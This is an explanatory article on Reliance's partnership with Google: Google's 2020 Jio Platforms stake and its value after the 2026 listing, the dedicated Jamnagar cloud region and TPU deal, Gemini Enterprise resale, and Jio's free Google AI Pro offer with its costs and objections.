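# Mukesh Ambani's AI partnership with Google and Sundar Pichai

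## The two companies and Google's 2020 investment in Jio Platforms

In August 2025 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, announced an AI partnership with Google. Google would set up data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat for Reliance's use and supply its AI to Reliance's businesses. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joined the announcement by video. Since October 2025 the partnership has also given customers of Jio, Reliance's telecom operator, free subscriptions to Google's Gemini.

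Reliance Industries Limited (Reliance) began in textiles and polyester and now produces and refines oil and gas, makes petrochemicals, and runs large retail, media and telecom businesses. Ambani makes his main announcements at its annual general meeting (AGM). Google and Meta each own part of Jio Platforms, the subsidiary that holds Reliance's telecom and digital businesses. Jio opened its mobile network in 2016 with free calls and very cheap data, and Asia Tech Review's *Reliance Jio heads for record India IPO* puts its share of India's wireless data traffic at around 60%. Jio Platforms had 524.4 million customers in March 2026. In August 2025, Reliance announced a newer subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, to build AI data centres, house partnerships such as the one with Google, and sell AI services.

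Much of Google's contribution is computing. A cloud region is a location where a cloud company runs data centres and offers computing services, including compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Google designs some of the chips itself, including its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the consumer app for using them. Google does not release Gemini's trained parameters, so customers rent access to the models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run it on their own machines.

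### The deal of July 2020

Google bought into Jio Platforms five years before the AI partnership. In July 2020, Pichai's *Investing in India's digital future* announced a $10 billion Google for India Digitization Fund. Google planned to spend the money over five to seven years, but committed 45% of it within the week. On 15 July, Ambani told the Reliance AGM that Google would take a stake in Jio Platforms, and called it "not just a financial but a strategic investment" (McGregor, 2020, *Google invests in India’s red-hot Jio Platforms to build cheap cellphones*).

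Google agreed to pay ₹33,737 crore ($4.5 billion at the time) for 7.73% of Jio Platforms. A crore is ten million, and a lakh crore is one trillion. Google's *Bringing internet access to millions more Indians with Jio* describes this as the fund's first investment. The price valued Jio Platforms at ₹4.36 lakh crore, according to exchange4media's *Reliance raises 3x India's AdEx during COVID lockdown* (2020). Google paid after regulators approved the deal. Daily Pioneer called it Google's biggest investment in an Indian firm.

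Google was the last of 13 investors that together bought nearly 33% of Jio Platforms in the spring and summer of 2020, for ₹1.52 lakh crore. The money helped Reliance clear its net debt well ahead of its March 2021 target. Facebook, now Meta, had opened the round in April with ₹43,574 crore ($5.7 billion), for a stake that The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026) puts at 9.98%. Private equity firms and Gulf state funds followed. Asia Tech Review lists $1.5 billion each from KKR and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and $1.2 billion from Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, with smaller sums from Silver Lake, General Atlantic and TPG. Facebook and Google together supplied just over half of the total.

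The two technology companies also seem to have paid less per share than the funds. Dividing each investment by the investor's 2026 shareholding gives about $6.50 a share for Google and $6.40 for Facebook, against roughly $7.25 for KKR, the Saudi fund, Mubadala and TPG. This assumes that none of them has bought or sold shares since 2020, and Google's unchanged 7.73% stake gives that assumption some support. A likely explanation for the gap is that Reliance wanted something from Google and Facebook besides money. Timing can't explain it, since Google signed after the funds had agreed to pay more.

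### A cheap phone and a cloud contract

Jio wanted a phone from Google. Alongside the share purchase, the two companies signed a Foundational Commercial Agreement, which AZB & Partners' *CCI Publishes its Approval of Google’s Acquisition of 7.73% Equity Share Capital* (2021) describes as a tie-up to develop a low-cost smartphone and a customised operating system for it. Google described the phone as an "entry-level affordable smartphone" with changes to Android and to its app store, the Play Store. It wrote that less than half of people in India had internet access and even fewer owned a smartphone. This hurt both companies, because people with basic handsets use little of the data Jio sells, and most of Google's services need a smartphone.

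The result was the JioPhone Next, which Ambani and Pichai presented at the AGM in June 2021. They promised it for September, but a global chip shortage delayed its release until November, when it went on sale for ₹6,499 or in instalments. It ran Pragati OS, a version of Android that Google and Jio had built for it. By 2023 Jio was trying to attract India's remaining 2G users with the Jio Bharat, a ₹999 keypad phone, which suggests that the smartphone had not reached many of them.

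The cloud agreement also announced at the June 2021 AGM matters more for what came later. Jio would use Google Cloud technology in its 5G network and services, and Reliance would move its core retail businesses onto Google's infrastructure. Google had therefore been supplying computing to the group for four years when Ambani announced the Jamnagar region. Microsoft was also a supplier, having signed a ten-year cloud alliance with Jio in 2019.

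### What the stake gives Google

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) gave the purchase its required approval on 11 November 2020. *The Waiting Period Is Over!* (2021), a summary of the order by the law firm Khaitan & Co, reports that the stake entitled Google to appoint a director and an observer to Jio's board. AZB & Partners, another law firm, also lists "affirmative and information rights". An affirmative right in an Indian shareholder agreement is in effect a veto, because the company needs the investor's consent for certain decisions. Neither firm says which decisions Google's rights covered.

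Google had no one on the board of Jio Platforms by the time the company prepared to list on the stock exchange. The ten directors named in the draft prospectus of June 2026 are Ambani, his three children, the non-executive director Manoj Modi and five independents. Asia Tech Review reports that listing would end the rights of both Google and Meta to nominate directors. The vetoes have probably gone as well, because India's securities regulator generally expects companies to remove early investors' special rights before the public can buy shares.

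Google's remaining influence is its votes, which give it little control. Reliance held 66.43% before the October 2026 listing and holds about 64.5% after it, enough to pass any ordinary resolution alone. Indian law requires a special resolution for weightier decisions, such as changing the company's articles. That takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so Reliance needs some outside support. But if every shareholder voted, Google and Meta together could cast only about 17% against, well short of the quarter needed to block a special resolution.

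The Competition Commission of India (CCI) considered whether Google and Jio might pool their user data and decided this was unlikely, because Google's 7.73% stake gave neither company unrestricted access to the other's data. It did not examine the matter further, but kept the option of acting later if data sharing harmed competition. The CCI's reasoning holds for Google as a shareholder but has little bearing on the data Google may handle as a supplier, which depends on the terms of each contract. The CCI had only the phone agreement before it.

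Its treatment of net neutrality, the rule that a network must carry all internet traffic on equal terms, has a similar limit. The CCI asked whether Jio might favour Google's apps with faster or cheaper access. The companies replied that Jio's telecom licence forbids discrimination by tariff or content and that a breach could cost Jio the licence. The CCI did not pursue the question further. Such a licence condition governs how Jio carries and prices traffic. Giving customers a free Gemini subscription is a different kind of favour, which nobody was considering in 2020.

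The CCI did obtain promises about phones. Reliance's retail arm was selling handsets that ran KaiOS, a rival to Android for basic phones, and the companies promised that it would keep selling them and would not let their quality decline to favour the new smartphone. Google promised to keep developing Android and not to degrade it for other manufacturers.

Jio appears to depend little on Google. The ten main risks in its summary prospectus include contracts with other Reliance companies and dependence on a small group of tower and fibre providers, but no contract with Google. Jio depends more on Reliance itself, which is the sole distributor of its prepaid services. Asia Tech Review calculates that Reliance's advance payments for recharge vouchers came to 77% of Jio's operating revenue in the year to March 2026.

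### What the stake is worth

Jio Platforms listed in Mumbai on 28 October 2026, after the largest initial public offering in Indian history. It sold 27 crore new shares at ₹1,119 each and raised ₹30,213 crore, about a fifth less than June estimates. The shares rose nearly 27% on their first day. MK (2026), in *Jio Platforms ends debut 27% up, m-cap tops Rs 13 lakh crore*, put the company's closing market value at about ₹13.05 lakh crore.

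Google owned 690,854,775 shares. Its ₹33,737 crore works out at about ₹488 for each of them, which gives the following:

| | Price per share | Value of Google's holding | Multiple of what Google paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2020 | ₹488 | ₹33,737 crore | 1.0 |
| Issue price, October 2026 | ₹1,119 | ₹77,307 crore | 2.3 |
| First day's close | ₹1,417.35 | ₹97,918 crore | 2.9 |

The gain is smaller in dollars because the rupee has weakened from about 75 to the dollar at the time of the deal to about 95. The National's *Reliance’s Jio soars on market debut after Indian record $3.1bn IPO* (2026) reports a value of $137 billion for the company after its debut. At that valuation, Google's shares were worth roughly $10.3 billion, or 2.3 times the $4.5 billion it spent. That is an unrealized return of about 15% a year over six years, based on one day's share price.

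Google sold no shares in the offering. Under an earlier plan, each foreign investor would have sold 8% of its holding, which for Google meant about 55 million shares worth about ₹6,200 crore at the issue price. Jio dropped that plan, and a source told Kalra and Sharma of Reuters in May 2026 that the investors "were not keen to sell". The final offering consisted entirely of new shares, so, as Outlook Business noted, the proceeds went to the company and no existing shareholders sold. The prospectus also records no share transactions in the three years before June 2026. Google's percentage has fallen to about 7.5% only because the new shares increased the total.

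### Why Google would want Jio as a partner

Google's stake has done well as an investment, but it is unlikely to have motivated the 2025 partnership. Jio Platforms made a profit of about ₹30,000 crore in the year to March 2026. Google's 7.5% share of that was about ₹2,250 crore, or less than $250 million, a small sum for Google.

Jio's customers are a better explanation. In 2020, the CCI considered whether Google might withhold Android from rival phone makers. It concluded that this would make no sense, because Google earns most of its money from search advertising and therefore wants as many users as possible. Much the same reasoning applies to Gemini. Jio bills more than half a billion people and can make them an offer at little cost. The two companies had already tried to turn Jio's customers into Google users with the phone project. They are trying again with the AI partnership, this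 time with a product that smartphone owners can use without buying a new phone.

Google later also agreed to invest up to $1 billion in Bharti Airtel, Jio's main rival, according to Channel IAM. The regulator's announcement in India Education Diary, *CCI approves proposed combination involving Google International LLC and Bharti Airtel Limited*, describes a non-controlling 1.28% stake, again with commercial deals attached. Buying a small share of a telecom company while signing commercial deals with it looks like Google's usual way into the Indian market, and Jio is the largest example.

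Google's 2020 investment gives it a stake in only part of the newer partnership. Google owns shares in Jio Platforms, so if free Gemini subscriptions keep customers on Jio's network, it gains a little as a shareholder as well as gaining users. It has no such stake in Reliance Intelligence, which belongs directly to Reliance, and at Jamnagar it is a supplier to Reliance.

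## The dedicated Google Cloud region at Jamnagar

Ambani announced the partnership at Reliance's AGM on 29 August 2025, just after introducing the subsidiary Reliance Intelligence. He said work had already begun on the subsidiary's gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar, where Reliance runs its oil refinery. Data-centre companies measure their sites in megawatts or gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

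According to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 29 August 2025* (2025), Ambani described a "deeper, holistic partnership for AI" that would combine Reliance's experience of building large assets with Google's cloud and AI technology. He did not mention a cloud region. In the video message that followed, Pichai said Google and Reliance were establishing "a Jamnagar Cloud region, built for and dedicated to Reliance". Google Cloud would provide the AI and compute, Reliance the clean energy, and Jio the network. The region would support the use of AI across Reliance's businesses, including energy, retail, telecom and financial services.

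Pichai also said that Google Cloud was Reliance's largest public cloud partner and already ran critical systems for the group. The region therefore looks like an extension of the 2021 cloud agreement, with the computing moved onto Reliance's own land. Neither he nor Ambani gave the region's size, cost or opening date.

Ambani then announced a joint venture with Meta to offer its open-weight Llama models to Indian businesses, and Mark Zuckerberg appeared by video too. Ambani called the Meta venture's AI "sovereign", a word he had not used about Google's.

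### Who supplies what

The companies issued a release the same day, which appears in Reliance Industries' *Press Releases* as *Reliance and Google Cloud Expand Partnership to Accelerate India's Growth with AI*. According to the release's text in Indian Chemical News' *Reliance and Google expand partnership for India's AI growth*, Reliance will design, build and power the data centre and its network infrastructure. Cloud companies more often build their own data centres or lease space from a specialist.

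Reliance has to build to Google Cloud's global specifications and meet its service-level standards. Such specifications typically cover things like backup power, cooling and physical security. Service levels are promises about reliability, such as the share of each month a service must be available. If Jamnagar meets both, Reliance's engineers should be able to move software there from Google's other regions without rewriting much of it.

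Google's main contribution is its AI Hypercomputer, a package of hardware and software that Google Cloud sells for training and running large models and can install at many sites. The hardware includes TPUs and NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most of the world's AI. A fast network links thousands of these chips so that they can work on one model together, and storage systems feed them data quickly enough to keep them busy. The software includes frameworks for writing models, such as JAX and PyTorch, a compiler that turns the code into instructions for the chips, and schedulers that divide the work between chips and restart it when one fails.

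Google sells all this as a package because the parts depend on each other. During training, thousands of chips exchange results many times a second, so one slow connection or broken chip can hold up the rest. It is not public whether the Jamnagar region will run mostly on TPUs, mostly on NVIDIA's GPUs or on both.

Google will also supply generative AI models and development tools, according to Gizbot's *Reliance AGM 2025*, and Jio's fibre will connect the site to Mumbai and Delhi. Google's two existing Indian regions are in those cities, so the link would let Reliance move data between Jamnagar and systems it already runs on Google Cloud. Distance should matter little, since Jamnagar is about 500 kilometres from Mumbai and 1,000 from Delhi. That adds only a few milliseconds in each direction, far less than an AI assistant usually takes to begin its answer.

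The arrangement uses what each company already has. Reliance owns land at Jamnagar, has decades of experience building heavy industry there, and is developing its own solar power, but it has no chips of its own and no model to match Gemini. Google gets a large, long-term customer without paying for the building.

### What "dedicated to Reliance" means

Anyone with an account and a means of payment can rent computing in an ordinary Google Cloud region. Many customers share the same machines, which keeps costs down because one customer can use chips that another isn't using. Google's software keeps each customer's data and programs separate. Google decides how much capacity to install and sets the prices.

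A dedicated region has a single customer, so Reliance would not have to compete with other companies for scarce AI chips. It has also chosen the location and the power supply. But it has to find enough work for the whole site. It has many possible uses for the capacity, since Jio has half a billion customers and Reliance's shops handled 1.93 billion transactions in the year to March 2026. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so even a group this large has reason to sell capacity it does not use.

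Indian Chemical News reports that the Jamnagar region will enable Reliance to "develop and provide" AI services to large and small businesses, start-ups, developers and public bodies. The region is still a dedicated one because Reliance remains Google's only customer there. For example, a state hospital that wanted a Marathi-speaking voice assistant could buy one from Reliance, which would run the service on Google's technology at Jamnagar, set the price and deal with any complaints. In a public region, the hospital could rent the computing from Google and build the assistant itself.

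The contract is not public, and it is unclear whether Reliance will sell only finished services or also rent out raw compute. Google's role in deploying the AI Hypercomputer suggests that it will own the machines, but Reliance could be buying or leasing them. It is also unclear whose staff will run the region day to day.

### The TPU agreement of October 2025

Two months later, on 30 October 2025, Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* announced that Reliance Intelligence had also become a "strategic partner" of Google Cloud in giving Indian organisations more access to Google's TPU chips. The companies said this would let more organisations train and deploy larger models and run them faster.

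The companies did not say how many TPUs would be available, where, from when or at what price. In the same release, they were much more specific about the free Gemini subscriptions, which they valued at ₹35,100 per user.

Without a stated location, it is hard to tell what Reliance has agreed to do. For most of the TPU's history, customers could only rent the chips through Google Cloud, whereas they could buy NVIDIA's GPUs and install them anywhere. Reliance might therefore find Indian customers for TPUs in Google's own data centres, which would require no construction. Or Google might install TPUs at Jamnagar and let Reliance sell time on them, which would add computing capacity in western India.

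The wording fits either arrangement, but the first seems a little more likely because the release does not mention Jamnagar and also names Reliance Intelligence as a sales partner for Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for building AI agents. But the release presents the TPU agreement as part of Reliance's plan to build multi-gigawatt computing capacity of its own, which favors the second.

Price matters just as much to an Indian start-up. TPUs offer an alternative to NVIDIA's chips, but developers need to adapt software they have written for NVIDIA's programming tools. Few will do so unless TPUs are clearly cheaper or easier to get.

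### What exists in December 2026

Reliance has announced three data-centre projects at Jamnagar, which are easy to confuse because it is building and powering all of them:

| Project | Main user | Chips | Announced size | Announced date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud region | Reliance | Google's AI Hypercomputer | None | None |
| Reliance Intelligence's own capacity | Reliance | NVIDIA GB300 | 120 megawatts in the first phase | End of 2026 |
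| Data centre for Meta | Meta | Not announced | 168 megawatts | Mid-2028 |

At Reliance's AGM on 19 June 2026, Mukesh Ambani told shareholders that Reliance Intelligence was moving from planning to execution, and left the details to his son Akash, the managing director of Jio Platforms. Akash Ambani called the scarcity and high cost of compute the biggest hurdle for AI in India, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). He promised that Reliance would commission the first 120 megawatts of its own capacity at Jamnagar by the end of the year.

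Reliance was also bringing a first batch of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs into service. Akash Ambani said they were equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s for inference, and that the capacity could grow to over 200,000 once all 120 megawatts were working. The industry often uses the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power. The actual number of GB300s is much smaller. A standard GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 120 megawatts could power about 60,000 of them at most. That would make each one worth at least three H100s and put the first batch at around 20,000 chips. The batch would equal fewer H100s for training, where newer chips have generally improved less.

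The site's chips may arrive before its clean power. Akash Ambani said that Reliance's solar project in Kutch, elsewhere in Gujarat, would supply all the site's electricity. But his brother Anant told the same meeting that the transmission line from Kutch to Jamnagar was still under construction. If the line is late, Reliance will have to run the first phase on electricity from the grid or from its own plants at Jamnagar.

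None of these figures describe the Google region. Akash Ambani discussed Google separately, under partnerships, where he said the relationship had "deepened into a truly AI-first collaboration" and cited the free Gemini subscription for Jio customers as the example. Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) likewise attributes the 120-megawatt project to Reliance Intelligence and its chips to NVIDIA.

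Reliance Industries' annual report for 2025–26 follows the same pattern. Its chapter on Jio and AI, *Digital Services*, mentions a plan to spend ₹10 lakh crore (over $100 billion) on data centres, but mentions Google only in connection with the free subscriptions. In his letter to shareholders of 27 May, *Chairman and Managing Director’s Statement*, Mukesh Ambani promised "sovereign AI capabilities" but did not mention Google or the region.

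No opening, launch date or planned size for the Google region appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The region could still be running, since Google advertises its public regions so that customers can choose between them but has no need to advertise one that only Reliance can use. However, Reliance was keen to give shareholders figures for its NVIDIA chips, and it would have had an obvious reason to mention a working Google region too. The region was therefore probably still being planned or built, at least as of June.

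There is no report that the first 120 megawatts have started up either, although Reliance's promised deadline is the end of December. The company could put Google's region on the same campus and share power and cooling between the two, but it has not said whether it will.

### Meta at Jamnagar, Google at Visakhapatnam

Meta, another American technology company, has already agreed to use Jamnagar. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) links the agreement of 10 June to large cloud and internet companies' search for cheaper power and land. Reliance will build a 168-megawatt data centre within two years, with an option to expand it, and Meta will lease capacity there. Reliance will also manage the building, its renewable power and its network connection. *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (The Pioneer, 2026) quotes the companies'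 statement that the site will "serve Meta's global infrastructure".

Reliance has much the same role as builder in both projects, but the computing goes to different users. Google's region is for Reliance and the Indian customers it finds, while Meta's data centre is for Meta's own use, which may include answering requests from anywhere in the world or training its models. Meta's data centre is also larger than the first phase of Reliance's own capacity, so a good part of the computing at Jamnagar could soon belong to a foreign tenant. The terms of the Meta deal are also much more specific than those of Google's, with a size and a delivery date.

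Google's largest project in India is on the opposite coast and doesn't involve Reliance. In October 2025, six weeks after the AGM, Google announced an AI hub at Visakhapatnam in Andhra Pradesh. Google Cloud's *Google Announces First AI Hub in India* (2025) lists India's finance and technology ministers and the state's chief minister among those at the announcement in New Delhi. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) described the hub as part of a $15 billion infrastructure investment in India.

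Google's partners at Visakhapatnam, a project with a published budget, are two of Reliance's rivals, AdaniConneX and Bharti Airtel. AdaniConneX is a data-centre company half owned by the Adani Group, which competes with Reliance in data centres and renewable energy. The group's chairman, Gautam Adani, is Mukesh Ambani's main rival among Indian industrialists. Airtel competes with Jio, and Google owns shares in both. At Jamnagar, Reliance is putting up the building for the Google Cloud region.

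Reliance and Google both work with other companies, which gives each some protection if the other fails to deliver. Reliance buys chips from NVIDIA, leases data-centre space to Meta and uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to help viewers find programmes on its streaming service, JioHotstar. Google works with whichever Indian company can supply the land, power or customers it needs.

It also limits what Reliance can charge for services from Jamnagar. An Indian business that wants Gemini or Google's chips can already rent them from Google's public regions, and Visakhapatnam should add much more capacity. Reliance would have to offer something extra, such as lower prices, services in more Indian languages or a sales force that reaches small firms. It has promised all three, but cheap power and a building it already owns will help mainly with lowering prices.

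## Gemini for Reliance's businesses and Jio's customers

Reliance has said a good deal about AI in its businesses since announcing the partnership, but it does not appear to have publicly identified any specific use of Google's models there.

### Inside Reliance

The fullest list of AI uses comes from the speech at the June 2026 AGM, published in FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026). According to the speech, Jio uses AI to manage its network, and Reliance Retail uses it to plan merchandise and run its supply chain, which reduces waste and keeps more products in stock. JioStar, the group's media company, uses it to make content in several languages, and the oil-to-chemicals business uses it to improve yields and save energy. The speech includes no supplier names for these uses and no figures for the savings. The list omits financial services,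 which Pichai had said would use Google's AI.

Some of this work probably doesn't involve Gemini. Refiners have long used mathematical models to set temperatures and flow rates from sensor readings, and predicting a shop's shampoo sales is also mostly numerical. A large language model adds little to either task. Google could still be the supplier, because companies also train and run forecasting models on Google Cloud, and Reliance agreed in 2021 to move its core retail businesses there. JioStar's multilingual work would suit Gemini better, but it would also suit several rival models, including OpenAI's, which JioHotstar already uses.

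Jio usually presents its technology as its own. In its annual report, Reliance Industries credits Jio's digital services to "indigenous technologies" and mentions AI tools that optimise the network, without naming an outside supplier for either. At the June AGM, Jio demonstrated an assistant that joins a phone call when someone says "Hey Jio". It can transcribe up to ten speakers, send everyone a summary and book a cab. A second agent, in the MyJio app, can find a roaming pack or activate a new eSIM. Jio did not identify the model behind either assistant. It could be Gemini, a version of Llama or Jio's own model. Companies often leave suppliers out of shareholder speeches, so the omission proves little, although the same speech did mention NVIDIA's chips at Jamnagar.

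### Selling Gemini Enterprise to other companies

In the October 2025 release, Reliance Industries also announced that Reliance Intelligence would market Google's Gemini Enterprise to Indian organisations. Reliance Intelligence would also build its own ready-made agents, which customers could choose alongside those from Google and other developers.

An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with other software as its tools. Suppose a medicine wholesaler in Nagpur buys an agent from Reliance to handle late deliveries. The wholesaler connects the agent to its email, stock database and delivery system, and decides what the agent may read and change. When a pharmacist emails about a missing order, the agent's software sends Gemini the email, Reliance's instructions and a list of available tools. Gemini requests a search for the order. The software runs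 the search and sends back the result, which shows that the van has broken down. Gemini then requests the stock levels at a nearer warehouse and drafts an email offering delivery the next morning. An employee approves the email, and the software sends it and books the new delivery. Gemini chooses each step, but the software carries it out and can block anything the wholesaler has not permitted.

The wholesaler would still own its records, though Google's systems would process them. Google's standard cloud terms bar it from training its models on customers' data without permission. Reliance would own the instructions and connections that make up the agent, while Google would keep the model and the platform. Reliance's sales and support staff would probably know the wholesaler best. If Google raised its prices or retired a version of Gemini, Reliance could rewrite the agent for another company's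 model but would have to test everything again. The companies have not disclosed whether customers sign a contract with Reliance or with Google, or how the two divide the money.

Reliance has a competing product in its joint venture with Meta. Business Today reported Akash Ambani's promise that businesses using Reliance's own hosting would "retain ownership and control of their AI models". A customer of the Meta venture could move its adapted version of Llama to another data centre, but a Gemini Enterprise customer can't move Gemini, so Reliance's sales staff may end up offering the same firm two quite different arrangements.

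Neither company appears to have named a customer that bought Gemini Enterprise through Reliance, or published any revenue from it. Jio Platforms' accounts would not reveal this revenue, because the company reports all its business as a single segment and does not own Reliance Intelligence. Jio Platforms' draft prospectus lists "AI enterprise suite products" among its offerings for businesses, but does not identify whose models they use. Technology companies usually publicise their first customers, so a year without such an announcement suggests that sales are still small.

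### The free Google AI Pro offer

On 30 October 2025, Google began giving Jio customers 18 months of Google AI Pro, a paid plan with higher limits than the free Gemini app. *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025) lists more use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, and of its image and video generators, Nano Banana and Veo 3.1. It also lists 2 terabytes of storage and more use of NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user uploads.

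Customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans could claim the offer first. Outlook Business' *Reliance Ties Up with Google to Offer Gemini Pro Plan Free* reported that the 5G plans started at ₹349 and that customers would keep the benefit only while they stayed on one. Jio soon dropped the upper age limit, according to Mathrubhumi, a Kerala newspaper. Jio (2025) advertised an improved offer to students, with the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 5 terabytes of storage, and said people without a Jio number could buy a SIM to claim it.

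The companies had promised to extend the offer to "every Jio customer nationwide", but they kept the 5G requirement. Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2026* (2026) reports 268 million 5G customers in March 2026, so about half of Jio's customers could not claim it without changing their plan and, in many cases, their phone. The ₹349 minimum is also well above the ₹214 a month Jio earns from an average customer.

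In November 2026 Jio closed its free Google AI Pro offer to new prepaid customers. Chouhan (2026), in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*, reported that existing users could keep the rest of their 18 months if they stayed on an unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more. Jio now promotes a free subscription to the design software Canva instead. It introduced that offer in September, with a subscription of up to 12 months, according to Kanchwala in *Jio Offers Canva Premium Subscription Worth ₹4,000 For Free With Recharge Plans*. The Canva subscription's list value is about a ninth of the Google plan's. It is unclear whether postpaid customers can still claim Google AI Pro. Neither company appears to have explained the change, but it came just over a year after the launch, so their agreement on new sign-ups may have been for one year.

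They also have not published how many people signed up. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, Reliance Industries put the number at "Millions of Jio users". In June, Akash Ambani told shareholders that the plan was "already accessible free of cost" to hundreds of millions, roughly the number of 5G customers eligible for it. The number who claimed it might be three million or fifty million, and there is no public figure for how many use it regularly.

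Google's worldwide figures don't show how much the Jio offer increased Gemini's use. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini had passed 750 million monthly users, up from 650 million a quarter earlier. The Jio offer opened during that period and may have contributed, but many of the people who claimed it were probably already using the free version of Gemini and so added nothing to the total.

### What the subscriptions cost and who benefits

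Each subscription has a list value of ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month, about nine times Jio's average monthly revenue per customer. If ten million people activated the plan, the subscriptions' total list value would be ₹35,100 crore, slightly more than Google paid for its stake in Jio Platforms.

The real cost to Google is far lower. It loses a sale only when someone who would have paid takes the free plan. If one in fifty of those ten million people would have paid full price for 18 months, Google would lose about ₹700 crore. It also has to pay for storage and for the chips and electricity used to produce answers. People who make a lot of video can be expensive to serve, but many who claim a free plan will hardly use it, and very few will fill 5 terabytes. At an average of ₹50 a month each, serving ten million people for 18 months would cost ₹900 crore. Both the one in fifty and the ₹50 are guesses,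 but doubling them would still leave the total below a tenth of the list value.

It is not clear who pays for the offer. Outlook Business wrote that it came "without any additional cost to Jio", which may be a slip for "Jio users". The investment site INDmoney guessed in *Reliance bets on AI with Google Gemini Pro* that Reliance was covering the cost or sharing it with Google. Google probably pays most of the cost, because it gains the new Gemini users.

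Google had competition for those users. OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free for a year to everyone in India, and Airtel customers could claim a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service listed at ₹17,000 a year, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google to Give Reliance Jio Users Gemini Pro Access Worth ₹35,100*. Google was already giving Indian students a free year of its plan. The trade publication PPC Land called the Jio deal Google's most aggressive attempt yet to win consumers in India.

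The Gemini offer gives Jio's customers a reason to choose a ₹349 plan and stay on it. Business Standard's *India tops global active users for AI apps; telcos to monetise* (2025) reports that Bank of America's analysts argued AI bundles could help Indian telecom companies raise data use and revenue per customer. There is no good evidence yet that the Gemini offer has done so. Jio added 77 million 5G customers in the year to March 2026, but the offer was open for only five months of that year, and Jio was moving people to 5G anyway.

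### When the free period ends

The earliest subscriptions run out around the end of April 2027, the first test of whether Jio's customers will pay for Gemini. The results will come in gradually, because people who signed up in November 2026 have until about May 2028. At the present list price, keeping the Gemini plan would cost more than five times as much as the ₹349 mobile plan it was bundled with.

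Few Indians have paid for AI apps so far. India accounted for about one in five downloads of generative AI apps worldwide in 2025, according to Sensor Tower data cited in The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*, but for only about 1% of in-app spending (The Mainstream, 2026). As the free offers spread, in-app spending in India fell by 22% in November 2025 and 18% in December, and ChatGPT's Indian revenue fell by a third in November. In-app figures exclude subscriptions bought on websites, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap between downloads and spending.

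OpenAI will find out sooner than Google whether users will pay once a free plan ends. ChatGPT Go's first free years ended in November 2026, and the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). There seem to be no public figures yet on how many people have stayed. Since ₹399 is about a fifth of the list price of Google AI Pro, Google may need to offer Jio's customers a cheaper plan or let most of them return to the free version of Gemini. The second outcome might suit Google well enough, given how much it earns from advertising.

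### Objections to free AI bundles

One worry is that people will come to depend on a service while it is free. INDmoney, which was enthusiastic about the offer, described the strategy as "lose money upfront, gain data, loyalty, and long-term user dependency". Google's storage may be harder to give up than its chatbot. Anyone can switch from Gemini to ChatGPT in a minute, but a free Google account holds only 15 gigabytes. When the subscription ends, a family with 200 gigabytes of photos will have to pay for storage, move the photos or delete them. An account that stays over its limit can stop receiving email.

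Privacy is another concern. NewsX reported that global technology companies come to India partly to collect data that will improve their services. Unless the user changes a setting, Google can use conversations in the consumer Gemini app to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them. Google AI Pro subscribers therefore have less protection by default than businesses using Gemini Enterprise. India's new data protection rules will not take full effect until May 2027, just after the first subscriptions expire.

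The offer also links a Jio number to a Google account. Because the benefit depends on the customer's mobile plan, Jio presumably has to tell Google when someone stops qualifying. The CCI's 2020 review did not cover this small exchange of data.

Free subscriptions may also hurt Indian start-ups. A small company that charges ₹199 a month for a Hindi study assistant has to compete with a free Google product that India's largest mobile operator promotes in its app. Start-ups that sell specialised software to hospitals or factories are at less risk. Reliance could even be undercutting itself, since it plans a service called JioLearnIQ to help students learn in their own languages, and Jio has been advertising Gemini to students as "a study partner".

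The companies defend the offer as a way to widen access to AI. Jio argued that the plan's normal price was more than many Indians could afford, and Woodward and Ben-Yair wrote that they wanted more people in India to have Google's most powerful models. Reliance also told shareholders that it was investing in Indian AI start-ups. A student who could not have paid ₹1,950 a month benefits from the offer. But the companies have not said what that student will pay after 18 months, and someone who buys a prepaid Jio SIM today can no longer claim the offer.

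## Whether the partnership fits Ambani's call for AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to run and govern the AI it relies on without permission from another country or a foreign company. Ambani called for similar control over data before Google bought a stake in Jio.

On 18 January 2019, at an investment summit in Gujarat, Ambani called for a movement against "data colonisation" and compared it to Gandhi's campaign against British rule. According to The Week (2019), he wanted India's data to be owned and controlled by Indian people, not by "corporates, specially global corporations". C. Raja Mohan, writing in The Indian Express (2019), saw the speech as part of a worldwide effort by private capital to shape the rules of the digital age. The rules Ambani wanted would also have favoured Jio over foreign rivals. Eighteen months later, he had sold shares in Jio Platforms to Facebook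 and Google.

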